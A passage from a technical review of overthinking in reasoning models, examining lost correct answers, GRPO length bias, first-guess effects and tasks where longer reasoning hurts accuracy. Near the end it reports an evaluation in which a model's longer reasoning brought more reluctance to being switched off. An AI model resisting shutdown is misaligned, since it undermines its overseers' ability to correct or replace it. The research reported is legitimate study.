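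Caldarella and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time as well as by their ability to reason. They also conclude that shortening the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because wasting tokens and losing correct answers are separate failures. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks from the figures.

### How many of the lost answers are lucky guesses

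The oracle gives lucky guesses the same credit as solutions. If a model guesses independently at random among four options at each of five prefixes, it is right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, so random guessing alone would give the oracle a score of 76%.

Luck could explain a large part of the gain on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. With full reasoning, Qwen3 gets 44.2% of the questions wrong. If it guessed on those questions before reasoning, a quarter of the guesses would be right. That alone would add 11 points to the oracle's score, half of the observed gain, and the model gets many more chances as it reasons. But its answers are not independent guesses. With more than a hundred independent guesses per question, the oracle would find the right option almost every time, yet it failed on more than a fifth of the questions.

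Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck by pointing out that harmful overthinking is more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. Free-form answers are harder to guess, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two groups contain different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder or led to longer traces. A cleaner comparison would ask the same questions with and without the options.

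The AIME result is harder to attribute to guessing, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But a model may still consider a few plausible values and pass over the right one without a good reason for it. The sample is also small. All of Qwen3's percentages are whole twelfths (58.3% is 7/12 and 91.7% is 11/12), so it may include as few as 12 of the 30 questions.

Reasoning traces show that some models give up an answer they have properly worked out. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, examined 80 cases in which DeepSeek's 32B model answered an AIME question correctly with a smaller token budget and wrongly with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. In one example, the model reached the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens, its reasoning raised the possibility that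 it had counted some cases twice, and it changed the answer to 198. In the other 26 cases, the model drifted into different approaches or its output broke down.

Caldarella and colleagues also looked for causes by having another language model compare the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 traces from the models that reason about images. Misread images and faulty logic were the usual causes, and arithmetic errors were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread the picture and answered five. But the judging model was instructed to choose one of these three causes even in unclear cases, so it could not report that a model had never really worked out the correct answer.

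Mo and colleagues did allow for that possibility in the reverse case, where a rule stops at a wrong answer after several probes agree. Two people labelled 134 such stops. In 57%, the model hadn't settled on the answer, and in another 19% the answer came from the format of the probe. If wrong forced answers are so often unsettled, some correct ones probably are too. Nguyen and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in correct early exits, where the preceding reasoning sometimes gave the answer little support.

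Their study also includes the best test of whether lost answers are more than sampling noise. They cut traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each one. If further reasoning never did harm, the chance of a correct answer would stay level or rise along the trace. Estimates from eight samples will sometimes fall by chance, so they fitted the closest curve that never falls and simulated how much decline sampling noise alone would produce. The real declines could be larger than the simulated ones. Further reasoning can therefore make a model less likely to answer correctly, although this test doesn't show how many correct final answers are lost this way.

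The text of failed traces offers weaker evidence. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examines 960 attempts by Nemotron-4B at AIME 2024 problems, 32 per problem. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection, such as rephrasing without progress. This may have caused the wrong answers, or it may have appeared because the attempts were already failing.

The evidence shows that models do lose correct answers by continuing to reason, but less often than the oracle's results imply. The oracle's 22-point gain on GPQA is an upper limit, and the true figure could be less than half that.

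### Whether shorter reasoning loses fewer answers

Caldarella and colleagues base their second conclusion partly on an exit rule that stops the reasoning when the answer has stayed the same for several steps. The table gives averages for their models that reason about images.

| Rule | Accuracy | Steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after five unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
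| Stop after two unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Stopping after five unchanged answers appears to halve the length while nearly doubling the rate of lost answers, but these figures don't fit together. A trace that contains a correct answer at some point either ends correctly or counts as harmful overthinking. Adding accuracy to the harmful rate therefore gives the share of traces that ever contained a correct answer:

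full reasoning: 66.5% + 10.1% = 76.6%

stop after five unchanged answers: 64.3% + 18.4% = 82.7%

A shortened trace is the beginning of the full one, so it can't contain a correct answer that the full trace lacks. If both rows used the same traces and definition, the second total couldn't be higher than the first, and the harmful rate in the second row could be at most 12.3%. The rule with two unchanged answers narrowly fails the same check, with a total of 77.3%. The rows probably use different traces or ways of counting, so the reported rise in harmful overthinking is unreliable for both rules.

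Halving the length lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, however lost answers are counted, so the rule lost more correct answers than it saved. Similarly, the agreement rules tested by Mo and colleagues cut off many more corrections than mistakes. The fall in accuracy supports a narrower version of the conclusion, that removing steps by this kind of rule doesn't recover the answers that models lose.

Training may work better. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose whether to reason, lost fewer correct answers than VL-Rethinker, which learned to think more (8.6% against 11.1%). Their accuracy was almost the same, at 66.3% and 66.6%. DualMind-VLM's rate of lost answers is more than a fifth lower, which counts against the broader claim by Caldarella and colleagues that shorter traces fail to reduce lost answers, though they emphasise that the lower rate is still substantial. DualMind-VLM also had the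 lowest rate of all five models on at least four of the six image tests. On MMStar, for example, its rate was 7.1%, against 13.7% for VL-Rethinker.

The models in this comparison had different training, so something other than shorter reasoning may have caused the improvement. DualMind-VLM's traces also had about half as many steps, which gave the probe about half as many chances to hit a correct answer by luck. That alone would lower the measured rate, even if the model lost just as many real solutions. A better test would be to train copies of one model with and without a length penalty, then sample several answers at the same number of points in each trace.

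## Where the extra reasoning comes from

If overthinking is a training artifact, the main suspected causes are the outcome reward, which doesn't depend on response length, and the way GRPO uses that reward to update the model. A competing explanation starts with the guess a model forms before it begins reasoning.

### How much of a correct trace could go

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* includes both the proof mentioned at the start and a large measurement of overthinking. The researchers gave four models 60 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500, and sampled three traces per question from each model, with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended with the correct answer, and the measurement uses only those.

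They split each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so" and "wait". They then ran the forced-answer probe after each step, or at about 30 points in the longest traces, and looked for the first correct answer:

redundancy = 1 − (steps up to the first correct forced answer ÷ all steps)

For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a question about the domain of log x². The forced answer was already correct after the first step, so the redundancy was 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. A 45-step conversion between number bases had no redundancy, because the forced answer was wrong until the last step.

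The table shows the average redundancy. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini, a model without long reasoning, produced the forced answers from the same partial traces.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini answering | MATH500, GPT-4o-mini answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 67.5% | 61.3% | 34.1% | 52.0% |
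| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 33.5% | 31.0% |

Judging by the models' forced answers, 61% to 93% of the steps in a correct trace came after the model could have answered. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, one step was enough for at least half of the traces. The share of redundant steps was lower on harder problems, but it was still 46% to 85% on the hardest level of MATH500.

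A correct answer after one step doesn't show that the step contained the solution. In a problem about seating people around a table, the first step only set up the calculation, yet the model gave the correct answer when forced to answer at that point. Its full reasoning continued for 140 more steps. The prompt for the forced answer ends with an open answer box, so the model can't finish a calculation in writing. It may therefore have known the answer, or guessed it, without any written reasoning. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by running the probe before the first step, but they didn't.

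GPT-4o-mini's answers suggest that this happens often with Qwen3. On MATH500, the measured redundancy was 91% when Qwen3 answered from its own partial traces, but 31% when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same traces. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style. Another possibility is that Qwen3 could answer many of these questions without reasoning and GPT-4o-mini couldn't. Either way, the remaining steps were unnecessary in hindsight. But continuing is more justified when a model has only an unchecked guess than when it has a finished solution, so not all of this redundancy is avoidable waste.

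The researchers also deleted one step at a time from complete traces. On MATH500, this changed the answer in only 0.9% of cases. But deleting an earlier step can't show whether the model needed it to find the answer in the first place, because traces repeat their results. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the steps were enough to recover the answer every time.

The token cap is another limitation, because the measurement excludes any trace that hits the cap before reaching an answer. DeepSeek's 7B model got at most 71% of its MATH500 attempts right here, compared with 93.3% in Arora and Zanette's tests. The cap probably removed many long attempts, and nobody knows how redundant those would have been.

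The 8,192-token cap may also have distorted a finding about length. In the longest tenth of each model's MATH500 traces, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 44%, while Qwen3's was 84%. The paper concludes that DeepSeek-R1 writes long traces when it has difficulty with a problem, whereas Qwen3 writes them by default. Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, which is more than 8,192 tokens can hold, so the cap evidently didn't apply to that model. DeepSeek-R1's averaged about 4,500 words, much of it mathematics, and the cap may have cut some of them off.

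### The theorem about outcome rewards

In the proof, the reasoner can try to advance, idle or stop. A problem requires K successful advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The reasoner earns 1 if it has at least K successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that no policy (a rule for choosing the next move) with a finite expected length is optimal.

The argument has three steps:

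1. Take any policy with a finite expected length, and let M be the number of attempts it makes before stopping.
2. All M attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^M, which is above zero, so the policy sometimes stops without the answer.
3. A second policy copies the first but refuses to stop before it has K successes. It always succeeds, so the first policy wasn't optimal.

The mistake is in the second step. The formula (1 − p)^M is correct only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on how the attempts turned out. A reasoner that keeps trying until it has K successes never fails, and it needs K/p attempts on average, which is six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. This policy earns the highest possible reward with a finite expected length, so the theorem is false as stated.

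The second policy in the proof is a counterexample. It checks whether it has K successes before it stops, and on average it makes at most K/p more attempts than the first policy. The proof therefore assumes that the second policy can tell how many successes it has but the first cannot.

The result does hold for a reasoner that can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded. All it can do is decide how many to make. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, its chances are as follows:

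| Number of attempts | Chance of at least three successes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 65.6% |
| 12 | 98.1% |
| 20 | 99.98% |

Another attempt always helps a little, so no finite number is best, but the gains soon become tiny. Going from 12 attempts to 20 adds less than two percentage points, which would be hard to detect with a training method that samples 16 answers per question. So even for this reasoner, the pressure towards longer traces would fade as they grew.

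Real models are somewhere between the two cases. Hu and colleagues describe models that keep deliberating because they fail to recognise a correct answer or can't validate their interim conclusions. But the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on activations suggests that models have some of the information they need to stop.

An outcome reward does not penalise idle moves, so it gives a model no reason to stop promptly. But it does not require overthinking either, so the paper's claim that it makes endless reasoning the only optimal behaviour is too strong.

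This also weakens the paper's advice that any fix must make the reward depend on length. If the reward doesn't favor any length, something else determines how long traces become, and changing that can shorten them too. The starting model clearly matters. Wei and colleagues trained a base model with GRPO, without a length penalty, and it did more checking. Further GRPO training, also without a length penalty, made thinking 2% to 9% shorter in three Qwen3 models that could already reason at length.

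### Longer traces on questions already solved

If the reward doesn't decide the length, the cause must be elsewhere in training. One clue is that *Anti-Length Shift* found responses grew longer even on questions the model already answered correctly every time, where GRPO has no direct effect because every advantage is zero. The same growth appeared on test questions outside the training set, and during supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

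The pressure must therefore have come from other questions. The researchers counted words that signal hesitation or checking, such as "however" and "wait". These became more frequent on both easy and hard questions, but more so on the hard ones. The proposed explanation is that checking helps on hard questions, so training reinforces it there, and the habit spreads to easy questions because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

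A change in training supports this account. The researchers kept the reward the same but, in groups where every response was correct, truncated any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. A response earned 0 if truncation removed its final answer. In a group of 32, one such response gets an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others about +0.18, so a single case has a strong effect.

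The method truncated fewer than 0.5% of responses, all of them on questions the model was solving reliably. Even so, answers also became shorter on AIME 2024, where the model still failed about half the time:

| DeepSeek's 1.5B model on AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 15,498 |
| Trained without truncation | 51.5% | 6,879 |
| Trained with truncation | 52.2% | 5,151 |

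Training capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, roughly half this model's usual length on AIME, so the cap acted as a length limit, much as in ThinkPrune. But most of the reduction in length came without the truncation. If pressure on easy questions shortens answers to hard ones, pressure on hard questions can plausibly lengthen answers to easy ones.

### Rewarding whatever accompanies success

The spread of extra reasoning from hard questions to easy ones doesn't explain why training reinforces rechecking after the model has the answer. GRPO gives every token in a successful trace the same advantage, but this alone doesn't favour rechecking. If right and wrong answers contain equal amounts of rechecking, the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it cancel out.

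Suppose instead that a group has four right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and four wrong ones, each with −1. Three of the right answers include a recheck, but only one of the wrong ones does. The advantages of the answers with a recheck add up to 3 − 1 = +2, and those of the others to 1 − 3 = −2. Training then makes rechecking more common, even if no recheck ever changed an answer.

The difference in repeated answers that Wei and colleagues found is an imbalance of this kind, though it was slight early in training. To weaken the link between success and repetition, they added edited traces to the training groups:

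1. They found the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer from the trace.
2. From there, they looked for the first point at which the model, when asked for a final answer, gave the same correct answer and closed its reasoning.
3. They removed the rest of the reasoning and had the model write a new conclusion.
4. If the conclusion was still correct, the edited trace scored 1. Unedited correct traces scored 0 and wrong ones −1.

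The original trace's lower score also applied only to the part it didn't share with the edited trace, so that training wouldn't discourage the steps that had led to the answer.

The method shortened thinking by an average of 22% to 28% on five tests in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy rose slightly for the two smaller models and fell from 80.8% to 79.8% for the largest, with 30 billion parameters. GRPO with an ordinary length penalty shortened thinking by only 2% to 6%. On a selection of AIME problems, most of the reduction was in the reasoning after the correct answer first appeared, which the method was designed to cut.

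This shows that changing the training signal can change how much a model keeps checking after it reaches an answer. It is weaker evidence that shared credit caused the habit, since a reward for stopping early would probably reduce rechecking whatever its cause.

Models have some of this habit before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that its answers to 500 MATH questions already contained remarks such as "wait" and "verify the problem". Self-reflection was more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero but didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased a behaviour that the base model had learned from ordinary text.

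### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

The same paper identified the clearest training artifact, the division by answer length in the original GRPO formula. If two answers in a group of four are right and two are wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Each token's weight in the update is its answer's advantage divided by that answer's length.

| Answer | Length | Advantage | Push per token |
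|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 tokens | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one. It also encourages each token of a short right answer more strongly than each token of a long one. As *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, this formula therefore favours longer responses when training uses only wrong answers and shorter ones when it uses only right answers. The overall effect depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the pressure towards length should be greatest when the model fails often.

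To test the effect, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with an outcome reward, once with the original formula and once with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With the original formula, they kept growing even after the reward began rising more slowly, but the correction limited this growth. The model trained with the correction also gave substantially shorter wrong answers on five mathematics tests.

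Dividing by length therefore explains only some of the growth. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

The same error affected code for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, as well as GRPO. The researchers checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. Several teams had used such code to reproduce the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. Their results may have looked like independent confirmation that reasoning naturally becomes longer, but the runs shared a bias.

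Giving every token equal weight doesn't always shorten answers. In *Anti-Length Shift*, it lengthened AIME 2024 answers from 5,151 tokens to 6,334. This fits the table if most of the answers in that run were right, because the division then mainly favours short ones. The division can therefore push length in either direction, depending on how good the model already is.

### Questions that have no answer

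A reasoning model that keeps trying until it succeeds will never stop on a question that has no solution. It needs a rule for giving up, but an outcome reward doesn't teach one if every training question has an answer, because giving up then always gets a reward of 0.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* tested models on such questions. Some were formulas with undefined variables, such as the value of ln(a + b). Others were ordinary problems with a necessary number removed. In one, James runs three sprints several times a week, but the question no longer gives the length of a sprint. The table shows results for 582 altered GSM8K questions and their originals. The last column gives the share of altered questions on which the model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

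| Model | Original question | Number removed | Noticed and declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 tokens | 202 tokens | 46.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek's 32B model | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, wrote about the same amount whether or not the question had an answer. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the question had no answer. o1 still declined to answer more often than GPT-4o, so reasoning at length doesn't have to make a model worse at this task, though DeepSeek's models were much worse at it.

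DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed doubt early on that a question was solvable, then kept reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o read its traces on the altered GSM8K questions step by step, and 95.5% of them expressed this doubt. On average, it first appeared around the second step, in traces that averaged 54 steps. The model then reread the question, proposed assumptions about what the user might have meant, and questioned those too. Every trace on the formulas expressed doubt, but the model declined to answer only 6% of the formulas.

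An inability to recognise when to stop, which the theorem requires, does not easily explain this behaviour, because DeepSeek-R1 often identified the problem early and continued anyway. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning constrained length too little, and that other models learned the same behaviour from the outputs of models trained this way.

The fine-tuning experiment tested the second part by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. The fine-tuned model wrote longer answers to GSM8K questions in general. It also began to write more on unsolvable questions than on solvable ones, which it hadn't done before, and declined to answer the unsolvable ones less often.

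However, DeepSeek-R1 almost never declined to answer these formulas, and its responses averaged 4,757 tokens, so the training set consisted of unusually bad cases. The experiment doesn't show that 50 ordinary responses would have the same effect.

### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

The explanations so far cover how training rewards or spreads long reasoning, but not why a model rechecks one answer repeatedly and accepts another. *The First Impression Problem* attributes much of the difference to the model's first guess. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess two. If it then counts three, which is correct, the conflict with its guess leads it to check again.

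The researchers measured these guesses by making each model answer immediately, 64 times per question, using several prompts. They compared the guesses with the model's answer after normal reasoning, then split the questions into halves by the size of the disagreement. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 14B model on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with larger disagreements.

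On letter counting and the logic puzzles, the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whatever the size of the disagreement, and the difference in length came mainly from what they wrote afterwards. This makes it less likely that harder questions simply produced both worse guesses and longer traces. The AIME result is less convincing. It rests on 30 questions, and disagreement there is the numerical distance between the guesses and the final answer, which tends to be larger when the answer is large.

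Two experiments with DeepSeek's 14B model tested for a cause, not just a correlation. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer, then let it continue. It wrote 31% to 54% fewer tokens after that point. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tests, with correct answers on AIME 2025 going from 11 to 14 out of 30. The proposed explanation is that rereading the question revives the guess. When the model was about to write a word such as "wait", it paid more than four times its usual attention to the question. But a model that can't see the question also has less to check its answer against, so this result would be likely whatever started the checking.

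The second experiment changed the guess itself. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements that gave answers to specific letter-counting questions. The answers were wrong for questions on which the model had guessed well and right for those on which it had guessed badly. The researchers trained control models on similar statements about other questions.

| What the model learned | Tokens | Accuracy | Control model |
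|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where it had guessed well | 454.9 | 83.4% | 355.5 tokens, 89.5% |
| Right answers where it had guessed badly | 412.1 | 76.6% | 600.8 tokens, 67.0% |

A bad guess made traces 28% longer, and a good one made them 31% shorter. This is good evidence that the guess affects how long the model reasons, but only for letter counting, where traces are short and the model already makes many mistakes.

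The researchers then tried four existing remedies on letter counting. They fine-tuned the model on its shortest useful reasoning, used the same material for preference training (DPO), steered its activations away from reflection (a method called SEAL), and used a classifier to stop it early. The table compares average trace length on questions with small and large disagreements.

| Remedy | Small disagreement | Large disagreement | Difference | As a share |
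|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 935 tokens | 1,229 tokens | 294 tokens | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 451 | 572 | 121 | 26.7% |
| DPO | 555 | 813 | 258 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 581 | 805 | 224 | 38.5% |
| Early stopping | 703 | 913 | 210 | 29.9% |
| Deleting the question | 727 | 838 | 111 | 15.2% |

Measured in tokens, the influence of the guess shrank under all four remedies but never disappeared, and fine-tuning reduced it almost as much as deleting the question did. The paper uses the percentages in the last column to conclude that the influence persisted under every remedy and in some cases grew. Those percentages exaggerate how well it persisted, because DPO cut so many tokens overall that a smaller difference became a larger share. On AIME 2024, fine-tuning lowered the difference from 3,828 tokens to 2,514, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.0%.

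A model's first guess and its reward may both contribute to the extra reasoning. A conflict with the first guess could determine which answers the model rechecks, while an outcome reward doesn't penalize long rechecking. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards may encourage repeated self-checking. If so, a length penalty should reduce the effect of a bad guess without improving the guess. None of the four remedies changed the reward in reinforcement learning, so this prediction remains untested.

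## Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Most of the tests so far are mathematics problems, on which extra reasoning usually wastes tokens and only sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models become less accurate the longer they reason. In July 2025 they reported results for nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B.

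Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic, even with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, and mostly didn't on a collection of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues therefore designed or selected tasks to produce this effect. Their results can show that it exists, but not how common it is.

### The tasks

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
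|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | You have an apple and an orange. Several sentences of irrelevant probabilities follow. How many fruits do you have? | 2 |
| Misleading Python | The same kind of question, interrupted by snippets of code that suggest other ways of counting | 2 |
| Famous Paradoxes | A sentence gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. How many rooms are there? | 1 |
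| Grades Regression | Predict a student's grade from hours of study, hours of sleep, stress level and other habits | The student's real grade |
| Zebra Puzzles | Clues link people to jobs and other properties. In which position is the designer? | The only position that fits every clue |
| Survival Instinct | Developers have built a better assistant and will unplug this one. Is the model okay with that? | None; the score is the share of answers that accept it |

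The first two tasks have 2,500 questions each, with one to five distractors per question. The largest Zebra Puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve without false starts, so the limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens was high enough for the models to solve them.

### Two ways to vary the length

In one design, Gema and colleagues set the reasoning length in the prompt, telling the model to use all of a budget such as 1,024 or 16,384 tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. They then compared average accuracy between budgets.

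In the other design, the prompt contains no instruction about length. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers rank the attempts from shortest to longest. They then compare the accuracy of all the shortest attempts with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

Both designs compare answers to the same questions, so harder questions can't explain a decline. Yet the results differ considerably.

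| Task | Length set in advance | Attempts ranked by length |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Accuracy falls for all three Claude models; no clear fall for the others | Falls for the Claude models, the open models and o4-mini |
| Misleading Python | Falls for the Claude models, rises for OpenAI's | Falls for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| Grades Regression, no examples given | Falls for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1; rises for Qwen3-32B | Falls for Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini |
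| Zebra Puzzles | Rises overall for the Claude models and o3-mini; no clear trend for the other five | Falls for all nine |

### Five failure modes

Gema and colleagues describe five ways longer reasoning goes wrong. The first is distraction, which mainly affected the Claude models. On Misleading Math, Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. On Misleading Python, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1 fell much further on Misleading Math, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the attempts were ranked by length. In some traces, the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, so it may have lost a correct answer by continuing.

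Distractors lowered accuracy most when they looked like part of the problem. When Gema and colleagues used remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

The second failure mode is treating a trivial question as a famous puzzle. OpenAI's models resisted the distractors in Misleading Math but did poorly on Famous Paradoxes. o3 did better on the paradoxes when the question contained more distractors, probably because they hid its resemblance to the puzzle. o3's problem was recognising the wrong puzzle, and its accuracy on this task didn't fall as it reasoned longer, but Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did get worse with larger reasoning budgets.

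The third is relying on plausible but weak evidence. Hours of study are the best predictor of the students' grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours when it didn't reason, but depended more on sleep and stress when it had larger reasoning budgets. This looks like a consistent mistake, which measuring error-incoherence would distinguish from random scatter. Adding 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt removed the decline in accuracy for every model except o3-mini. Those models could evidently reason at length about this task without getting worse when they had evidence about which habits mattered.

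The fourth is losing focus during deduction. On Zebra Puzzles, the shortest attempts worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. Gema and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle to stay focused, but accuracy fell across all nine only when attempts were ranked by length. When budgets were set in advance, four models generally improved with more reasoning, though Opus 4's accuracy dipped at intermediate lengths.

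The fifth concerns safety rather than accuracy. On Survival Instinct, the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with larger reasoning budgets. Its longer traces contained more statements of reluctance, though often with doubts about whether the preference was real. o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on this task, and most results on the 14 other safety tasks were flat or noisy.

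### Whether confusion explains both length and error

A model may get confused on some attempts at a question and not on others. If confused attempts tend to be both long and wrong, ranking attempts by length will make longer reasoning look harmful even when it isn't.

Suppose that 30% of attempts are confused, and that confused attempts are always longer than clear ones. Confused attempts are right 20% of the time, and clear ones 95%. Among five attempts, the longest is confused unless all five are clear, so the probability that it is confused is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The shortest is confused only if all five are, which happens 0.2% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 95% for the shortest attempts to 33% for the longest, even though length causes none of the errors. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% could have arisen this way.

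There is good evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy in mathematics. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many attempts at the same questions from 25 models. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. They then compared only pairs of attempts that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH500, the longer attempts were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

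This comparison only includes pairs of attempts that follow the same plan, so it may exclude cases where reasoning for longer makes a model abandon a good plan. Wang and Reid also used problems without distractors. Their result shows that length can be a symptom of a bad attempt, but not that it always is.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that longer traces were less accurate even among questions of similar difficulty, but that the share of failed steps in a trace predicted errors more consistently than length did. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an earlier hypothesis that short answers come from attempts that start well, while long ones come from attempts that start badly and never recover.

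The researchers address this objection by choosing the budget before each attempt begins and grouping attempts by budget rather than actual length. Attempts therefore don't end up in the long group just because the model was confused and ran long. The Claude models' decline on the counting tasks still appears with this method, as do the declines on Grades Regression and Sonnet 4's change on Survival Instinct. DeepSeek-R1's large fall on Misleading Math and the uniform decline on Zebra Puzzles don't.

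Setting a token budget may still affect what a model writes as well as how much. An instruction to use every token could push a model to discuss the distractors, because there is little else to write about in a question about two fruits. Gema and colleagues partly checked this by telling the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math, but Opus 4 lost less accuracy on Misleading Python than it had under the original instruction. The wording of the instruction therefore explains at most some of the decline.

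*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) also assigns the amount of reasoning in advance, using five prompts that ask for progressively more deliberation. On questions that could not be answered from the given information, models recognised this in 77.1% of trials when they answered directly and 62.1% with the longest reasoning. More than two thirds of that fall came between answering directly and the shortest reasoning (77.1% to 66.5%), so reasoning itself seems to have mattered more here than its length. On comparable answerable questions, accuracy started at 83.7% and changed by less than two points on average. The pattern fits DeepSeek-R1's tendency to doubt that a question is solvable and then continue anyway.

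### When distraction makes reasoning shorter

Distraction can also lower accuracy while shortening the trace. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. With these passages, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 3,711 tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 10,762, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview shortened its reasoning by 16%, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6%.

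In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, most of the cut in reasoning came after the first candidate answer, where the model would normally check its work. To test whether the inserted text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model continue the same traces under two prompts. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem.

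The effect on length may depend on whether the extra text looks relevant. Shakespeare has no obvious connection to a chemistry problem, whereas the probabilities in Misleading Math could be part of the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Noise* that models wrote more and were less accurate when the distractor was more similar to the question, but didn't write more when the distractor was longer.

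A length penalty might therefore help a model that dwells on relevant-looking distractors. It would do little for a model that already stops too soon, and might make it worse.

### Rewarding the reasoning in audio models

If longer reasoning hurts because of how developers trained the model, different training should reverse the pattern. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), Fan, Ren and colleagues report such a reversal in models that answer questions about audio recordings. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, was more accurate when it answered directly than when it reasoned first, and its accuracy fell sharply as they raised the limit on its reasoning length.

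They attribute this to inadequate training, in which the model never learned how to reason about sound. Their method, CESAR, uses GRPO with a reward that has five parts:

reward = 5 × correctness + format + consistency + keywords + (1 − length ÷ 256)

The consistency term measures how many concepts the reasoning shares with the question and with the final answer. It targets errors like that of another model, which counted three telephone rings in its reasoning and then answered two. The keyword term rewards signs of structured reasoning, such as comparing the options, and vocabulary from acoustics and music. The last term is a length penalty.

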